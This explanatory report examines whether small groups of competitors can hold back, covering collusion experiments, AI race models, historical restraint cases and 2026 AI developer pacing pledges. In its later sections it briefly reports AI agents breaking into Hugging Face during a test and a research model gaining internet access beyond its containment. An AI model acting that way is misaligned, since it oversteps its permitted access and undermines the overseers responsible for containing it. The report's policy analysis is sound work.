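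Pairs colluded more easily than larger groups when companies couldn't chat, but the number of companies made no significant difference when they could. Each setting had only six to nine markets, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The incentives alone can't explain why larger groups did worse without chat. In this kind of market, cooperation needed a weight on the future of at least 0.53 for two companies and 0.67 for six, and the rule for ending the game gave everyone at least 0.83. Larger groups could have profited from holding back, but they found it harder to settle on a plan without talking.

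Fonseca and Normann had earlier run a similar test with 168 students in markets of two, four, six and eight companies, where the company with the lowest price won all 300 customers. In most sessions, the participants first played without talking and then got a minute of typed chat before each round. Talking raised profits at every group size, including eight, where the theoretical threshold for collusion was 0.875, higher than the game's 0.83. Medium-sized groups gained most from chat, but smaller groups still did better with it than larger ones, so talk does not always cancel the effect of numbers. Some four-company markets started with chat and kept colluding after it ended.

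Two recent experiments frame the choice as an AI race. In one of them, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose each round between safe progress of one step and unsafe progress of one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the winner's chance of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants took no fewer risks when that maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that they were more likely to choose unsafe progress after their rival had done so, or when they had fallen behind. Only the winner bore the risk, whereas a shared risk would threaten both players, but the results show how easily a race can start with only two players.

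In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game in groups of two to five and found that unsafe play did not rise steadily as groups grew. This is weak evidence about companies because some models recited the rules correctly but lost track of the game.

### How long do cartels last?

Cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices or output, provide evidence from real markets. A 2006 research review by the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many broke up within a year and others survived for more than ten. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems.

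A cartel has to operate in secret and can't sue a member that cheats, so a lawful safety agreement might last longer. But a cartel makes money for its members as long as it holds, while a safety agreement may cost its members money.

Cartels are not clearly more common in industries with few companies. Fonseca and colleagues quote Levenstein and Suslow as finding "no simple relationship between industry concentration and the likelihood of collusion". Small numbers may still help, because two companies may be able to keep prices high without ever discussing them, leaving no cartel for investigators to find. Researchers also see only the cartels that somebody caught.

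### A race to build the first AI

Price-fixing models say little about the temptation to skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote an early model of that problem. It has *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
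3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and only the winner builds the AI.
4. The AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

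Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and its chance of winning is 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. Adding teams makes each one less careful because each is less likely to win and have its own AI cause a disaster.

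The formulas give these disaster risks when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

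The finding that knowledge of rivals raises the risk doesn't rule out a benefit from transparency, because these teams choose once and can't respond to what the others do. They can use the information only to judge how close the race is, not to catch a cheat. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also find that the result depends on the team with the highest score always winning, however small its lead. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge can reduce the danger, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

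### Are two labs safer than four?

In most of the newer models, more competitors mean more danger, but the danger is still high with only two. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Each extra lab gives the others another rival to take business from, and each lab then counts a smaller share of the danger as its own. For these figures, Gan assumes that adding a lab does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Going from three labs to two also helps much less than Gan's speed limit for all labs.

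*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or outdo people at a wide range of mental work. In this model, the more firms there are, the more of the pool goes to speed instead of safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

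The three economists think that one firm's credible commitment to go slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model with three labs, however, a small act of restraint by one has no effect on the others at the baseline values, and a large one makes them slow only part of the way.

Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may put off releasing AI so they can free-ride on their rivals' experience, which looks like restraint.

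### What small numbers can explain

Small size can help explain why a group easily reaches an agreement and notices when somebody breaks it, but not why its members want restraint in the first place. Even two companies are enough for a dangerous race. For frontier AI developers, how fast they can detect a breach and how much of the gain a cheater can keep probably matter more than their exact number.

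The chat experiments suggest that talking can make up for some of the disadvantage of being in a large group, which may help explain how the biologists of 1974 managed to agree. But talking doesn't guarantee restraint, since DuPont used its industry contacts to lobby against limits.

The conditions that help companies restrain themselves for the public's benefit also help them collude against the public. The retaliation threshold is itself a result about price-fixing. A few AI developers that could agree to train models more slowly could also agree to charge more, or to delay an expensive safeguard, as the American government once accused carmakers of doing with pollution controls. The markets where collusion continued after the chat ended could encourage anyone who hopes a few meetings would sustain a safety pact, but they would worry a competition regulator for the same reason.

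## Have other small groups held back, and when did it fail?

People remember the biologists of 1974 and DuPont because both eventually held back. Groups that considered restraint and dropped the idea left less to write about, and nobody can list the groups that never considered it. This creates a selection problem, because cases chosen for their outcome are poor evidence of how often it occurs. Suppose twenty small groups considered restraint, five practised it, and historians wrote about those five and one of the failures. A reader would find five successes in six cases, although the true rate was one in four.

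AI Impacts points out that if few early efforts against unfamiliar dangers have succeeded, the reason may be that people rarely tried or that such efforts tend to fail. Only the second would justify pessimism. Stanford law professor Hank Greely looked for cases where scientists had called for a moratorium and then met to sort out the issues. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, he reports finding only a couple, plus some near misses, and concludes that nobody can yet judge how well the method works.

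Four other cases, which ended very differently, help correct the picture. They aren't a random sample either, since all of them are well documented.

### Fission research, 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 scientists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden worked out that a neutron, an uncharged particle from the core of an atom, can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released two neutrons and those split other nuclei, twenty rounds would turn one split into about a million. Leó Szilárd, by then in New York, had been worrying about such a chain reaction since 1933. In a memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled wanting the physicists of England, France and America to discuss it privately and publish nothing if the danger proved real. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy.

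Only two groups, one at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, were doing the most important experiment, which tested whether fission releases neutrons. On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot that it might become necessary to stop publication, and said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilárd had given up. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

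Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that week. Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to ask the *Physical Review* to delay Columbia's papers, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a group working on fission in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but agreed to cooperate.

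Joliot refused. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, suggests he did so because one letter was already in print. The French physicists later gave Weart and others more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. A misleading American press release had also just given them the impression that somebody had beaten them to the discovery.

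Columbia then published too. Szilárd had wanted it to stay silent even without the French, but his colleagues didn't agree. He argued that Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because the Americans could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. In April the French estimated that each split releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support the research.

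Secrecy worked better once war had begun. British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission after September 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd suggested withholding the result, but George Pegram, who oversaw the group, eventually asked him to keep it secret. German physicists later concluded, wrongly, that carbon was unsuitable. They tried a rare form of hydrogen instead and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

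In June 1940 the Wisconsin physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, so that his National Academy of Sciences committee could decide which were safe to publish. He expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, and no government had taken part. The arrangement came slightly too late to stop two Berkeley physicists from describing the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material. They hadn't realised that their work had anything to do with fission.

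An agreement that failed when two laboratories mattered most succeeded a year later across a whole country. The war had made the danger obvious, and a few editors could stop nearly every important American paper. Secrecy had also become useful to the side that practised it, because the physicists were continuing their research and hoped that withholding the results would slow Germany down without slowing themselves. That is much easier to ask of competitors than a slowdown that applies to everybody. Foreign scientists could still publish their own discoveries, but they could not reveal American results that they had not found themselves.

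Holding back still put physicists at a disadvantage, especially younger ones who had not yet established reputations. Szilárd suggested a special fund to add to their salaries.

The usual dating method fits this case badly because Szilárd deliberately kept his warning private. But on 24 February 1939 the news agency Science Service publicly raised the possibility of an explosive chain reaction, quoting Fermi. Breit's system was working about 16 months later.

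### Bird flu experiments, 2012

In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that somebody might use it as a weapon. According to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, supporters replied that without such research the world might not recognise a natural pandemic strain in time.

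In January 2012, 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in H5N1 research. Like the biologists in 1974, they stopped at once, set an end date and accepted the limits themselves. They wanted time to explain the research's benefits and precautions to the public, and for governments to review their rules. Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends* (2013) reported that the pause lasted a year because the issues proved so complicated.

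All 40 researchers then signed the letter that ended the moratorium on 23 January 2013. "All 40 feel that the benefits outweigh the risks," Fouchier said, as quoted in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. An editorial in *Nature* described the question of risks and benefits as still unresolved. The letter supported restarting the research only in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Researchers with American funding didn't yet know whether they could resume.

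The pause therefore did what its organisers had promised, and it lasted six times as long as they had promised. But it let people who wanted to do the experiments decide whether the danger was acceptable. They may have been right, and they knew the virus better than most of their critics. Still, their unanimous vote to resume is weak evidence that the work had become safe.

Because a single escape might start a pandemic, any laboratory able to do the experiments could have defeated the purpose of the pause by continuing them. The signatories gave up a year of this research, but as long as their rivals waited too, nobody fell behind.

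The American government, which controlled much of the money, imposed longer limits. It halted funding for some experiments of this type in October 2014. On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) went further with a policy that forbids federal funding for work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, if the result could seriously harm society. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, worries that vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report.

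The policy also has a gap much like the one critics found in the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines. According to the policy itself, only a new law could stop all such research by American organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded work.

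### Automatic brakes, 2016

Carmakers kept a promise to make automatic emergency braking standard, though this meant adding a safety feature rather than holding back. On 17 March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to put it on virtually all new cars and lighter trucks by the production year beginning in September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) brokered the agreement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator (IIHS, 2016). Heavier pickup trucks and vans had until September 2025 (NHTSA, 2016).

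Each company reported its progress every year, and the results were public. In 2017 only four had automatic emergency braking as standard on more than half of their models. By August 2020 ten were fitting it to more than 95 percent of the vehicles they made, but five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). The last five, including General Motors and Kia, met the commitment in 2023, and IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* confirms that all twenty met it for lighter vehicles.

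The companies had set themselves an undemanding standard. According to Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles*, the brakes had to slow a car by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by at least 5 in both. A car that hit the obstacle at 15 miles per hour in the faster test could therefore pass.

Still, twenty companies did what they had promised. One reason is that one company's delay didn't make the others' brakes less effective. If Kia was late, Kia drivers and the people they hit were less safe, but a Toyota's brakes worked just as well. Each company also had to pay only for the equipment and could try to recover that cost in the price of the car. The yearly figures embarrassed the slowest companies, though nobody knows how many would have fitted the brakes anyway as the technology improved.

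The last companies complied a little over seven years after the promise and about 23 years after the technology first went on sale.

### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but all known life uses the same form of its DNA and proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of reversed molecules. Immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not stop it, because they often work by fitting the shape of their target's molecules. It could then spread among people, animals and crops.

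BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* dates the first warning about mirror life to 1992. But nobody assessed the risks thoroughly until building a mirror organism began to look possible, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries published their assessment in *Science*, arguing that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

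Some of the 38 had been trying to make mirror cells themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the group included recipients of a $3 million American grant, awarded in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". These researchers gave up an ambition that may have meant a great deal to them, but no existing product. A Think Global Health article by two of the 38 puts the technology 10 to 30 years away.

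The appeal has gained support since then. Participants at a 2025 conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a similar statement, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The American policy of July 2026 bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but as of September no government had passed a law against the research, according to Huxiu. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirms that mirror life still did not exist in November. No group is known to be working on it now, though *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have stated it as a goal.

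Some researchers doubt that the danger justifies a moratorium. Strategic News Service's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) names Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, as the only leading researcher in the field who did not sign. Zhu told *MIT Technology Review* (*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*) that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others consider a broad moratorium on early research premature. David Perrin, a Canadian biochemist, doubts the threat. He points to animal studies in which short mirror-image protein fragments provoked strong immune responses, and argues that several common antibiotics should still work.

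Scientists have so far given up little by not making mirror bacteria. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the bacteria appear to offer few benefits, while individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because they last longer in the body. Scientists can therefore develop the molecules without making the bacteria, as long as they can agree where that work should stop.

Scientists don't yet agree about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in every cell. It could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Sebastian Oehm, whose company develops mirror proteins, argues against allowing research right up to the last step before disaster, because even a small breach of that limit would put the world at risk. A contributor to *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, thinks legitimate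 laboratories must stop early enough that anyone intent on harm would lack the groundwork. That would make a holdout less dangerous, but it could also mean giving up valuable research. An earlier limit would therefore make this case less like the restraint scientists have accepted so far, which required them to give up little.

Kalra and colleagues warn that any actor who created mirror life could cause a global catastrophe, so one holdout would be enough to undo the agreement. They recommend that the United States promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects others are doing so. That advice makes sense because a mirror bacterium would threaten its makers too, and making a second one would protect nobody. They also want China involved early. The UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could reduce the cost of creating mirror life and let more actors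 attempt it, so this group may not stay small.

### What four cases can support

| Case | Warning | Commitment | Compliance | Could one holdout undo it? | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | February 1939 | Failed in April 1939; succeeded in June 1940 | Mid-1940, in the US | Yes in 1939, only partly in 1940 | War made secrecy useful to those who kept it |
| H5N1 experiments | 2011 | January 2012 | January 2012, for one year | Yes | The researchers decided when to resume |
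| Emergency braking | On sale from 2000 | March 2016 | 2023, for lighter vehicles | No | The fix cost little and progress was public |
| Mirror bacteria | 1992 | December 2024 | Not yet tested | Yes | There was little to give up |

The dates for braking and mirror bacteria are the least comparable. Carmakers had a fix to sell from 2000. But nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in 1992, so waiting until 2024 did no obvious harm.

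Four cases are too few to show how often small groups succeed, but they can disprove simple rules. Secrecy failed in 1939 even though only two laboratories were doing the crucial experiment, so having few actors isn't enough. Twenty carmakers kept their promise, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to adopt a fix.

More loosely, people held back when they gave up little, when the restraint was brief or when it helped their own side. We can't separate the effects of these advantages from those of the others, because they occurred together. The braking pledge, for example, combined a low cost with public reporting and no danger from holdouts. But none of the four cases involved competitors giving up something valuable for years while any one of them could have gained by going ahead alone.

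## What happened when AI developers called for a slower pace in 2026?

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI developers publicly agreed that they should improve their models more slowly. If they kept to this for years, they would be an example of competitors making significant sacrifices to hold back, which the fission, bird flu, braking and mirror-life cases did not provide. By early December, two of the four companies had put off some work for days or weeks. Six AI and chip companies had also accepted outside audits, but nobody had agreed to a common limit on pace.

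### Promises before 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No leading developer publicly paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In his September essay he asked what companies would have done with the time, since the models they had then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared using those models to study the dangers of later AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but companies could also have spent the six months working out how to check one another. In 2026 their employees were still asking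 for the means to do that.

Governments collected voluntary promises from AI companies. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and protect model weights, the trained parameters, from theft. More companies joined later. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company was to set its own thresholds.

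Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on the 2023 promises. The average score was a little over half of the available marks, although OpenAI got 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. The scores are based on public information, so some companies may have done more than they were credited for, especially on security. None of the promises required a company to slow down, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of restraint.

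Anthropic had made a stronger promise to pause alone, but weakened it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The October 2024 version allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause alone and kept a promise to delay that applied mainly when Anthropic had a significant lead. Anthropic justified the change with the same argument about the least cautious companies that it repeated in June 2026.

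### The calls of July to September

In July 2026, signatories of the employees' petition asked the American government to back international work on the means "to deliberately pace the frontier", so that the world would have the option later. They did not ask any company to slow down, which made the petition more cautious than its reputation. Their reason was that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than Axios counted. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing tools for pacing AI development before the government got involved.

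On 18 August, before the September promises, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). A month earlier, during a test, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The endorsements of 12 September came in quick succession, by Berkowitz's account:

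| Time (US Eastern) | Who | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published a 3,800-word essay calling for pacing |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

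All four men had reasons to speak besides the danger. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning, congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Brenner had made much the same argument to the biologists at Asilomar, where it helped produce real restrictions, so a promise made from mixed motives can still have value.

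The agreement had limits from the start. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dissented, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### What Amodei asked for in September

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He thought a more capable group with the same flaws could have caused a catastrophe, and that every developer should act as if the incident had been its own. He also thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies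 spent it on safety research.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company admits outside assessors, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
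3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify them.

Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to ABC News, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

The presence of evaluators does not in itself slow a company down. In September, Anthropic adopted on its own the part of the plan that would slow it least, and left the limits on progress to an agreement. This order was sensible because hidden progress can undermine a pact, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. But it meant that the first real change was a safety fix and not the restraint that made the headlines.

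Altman and Amodei also differed on how much companies could do before governments acted. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei thought some of the most useful coordination was legally difficult without government support. They were partly talking about different things, since a company can test its own models more carefully without consulting its rivals, but it needs their agreement to set a joint limit on the pace of development.

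For the global step, Amodei expected a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to be the easiest to agree on. He thought requiring governments to test models before release would be harder, and limiting recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. He argued that a country that went from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little, but conceded that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, they would fall behind.

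### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, eight days after Altman's endorsement, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before a model moves from research to use by staff or the public, OpenAI also requires a review and a safety case, which is an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough.

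OpenAI's eleven-day halt was restraint, because the company had the chips and staff to continue, and it came sooner than anything comparable from Anthropic. But OpenAI was responding to a particular failure, and it resumed work once it had an answer. The biologists of 1975 had also replaced a halt with containment, but they agreed their rules with most of their field and then with their main funder, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when containment was good enough. Such a short halt is also little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a slower pace when nothing had gone wrong.

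### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The voluntary accord covers safety controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

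Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is harsh on the audits but accurate about pace. Seventeen days after the leaders of four of these companies endorsed slowing down, all four companies signed the agreement, which contained no request to slow down. Amodei later welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators.

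The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have gone from promise to compliance in three months, whereas the carmakers took more than seven years with emergency brakes. But hiring an auditor is much less work than re-engineering a fleet of cars, and the auditors will start before the minimum standards exist.

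### The November essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned his plan into an outline for a federal law. Published on 30 November, it has five principles, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the dangers each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
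2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to accept the outside assessors that Anthropic had already agreed to admit.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days.
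5. **Pacing.** Once a model reached certain capabilities, its developer could not continue training or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

Risk assessments, tests and evaluators are mostly safety fixes, though a regulator could use a failed test to force restraint. The speed limit and the pacing rule, the main additions to what the accord covers, impose restraint from the start.

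Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also thinks people should still be able to sue a company for harm it causes through carelessness, even if the company complied with federal law. These positions are evidence against the suspicion that he wants a weak national law to block stronger ones.

Anthropic also announced steps of its own, which it calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models, the first and largest stage of building them, from November until at least January. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment (making AI behave as people intend), security and safeguards, and over 100 more are following. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January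 as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it immediately. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. If a company finished a better model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep its capability researchers from using the newest model about a sixth of the time, while a 90-day wait would keep them always one generation behind.

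Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the later start to pretraining. That makes the delay a clearer example of pacing than OpenAI's pause. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By his figures, Anthropic gave up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

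The four companies whose leaders endorsed pacing have therefore done very different amounts about it:

| Company | What its leader promised or endorsed | What it has done alone | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pacing; embedded evaluators | Begun work with evaluators, moved staff, delayed pretraining, paused general releases, adopted a 14-day wait | Industry limits, federal law, talks with China |
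| OpenAI | Pacing; embedded evaluators | Paused some training in August and its top models in September, tightened containment | A federal framework of safety standards |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's plan | No known delay | Working out the details |
| SpaceX | Agreement with Amodei | No known delay | Unspecified |

### Did anything slow down?

The best evidence about the pace of AI development inside a company comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving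 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a computer can grade. In other words, it had made about two years' worth of its former progress in one year. METR said that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

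| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

One possible explanation for the lower figure for all developers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress on messier work that is hard to grade may also have been slower. METR ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause of the current acceleration, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and took out most of the evidence that METR found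 most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the removals mean outsiders must take much of METR's judgement on trust.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds:

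1. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
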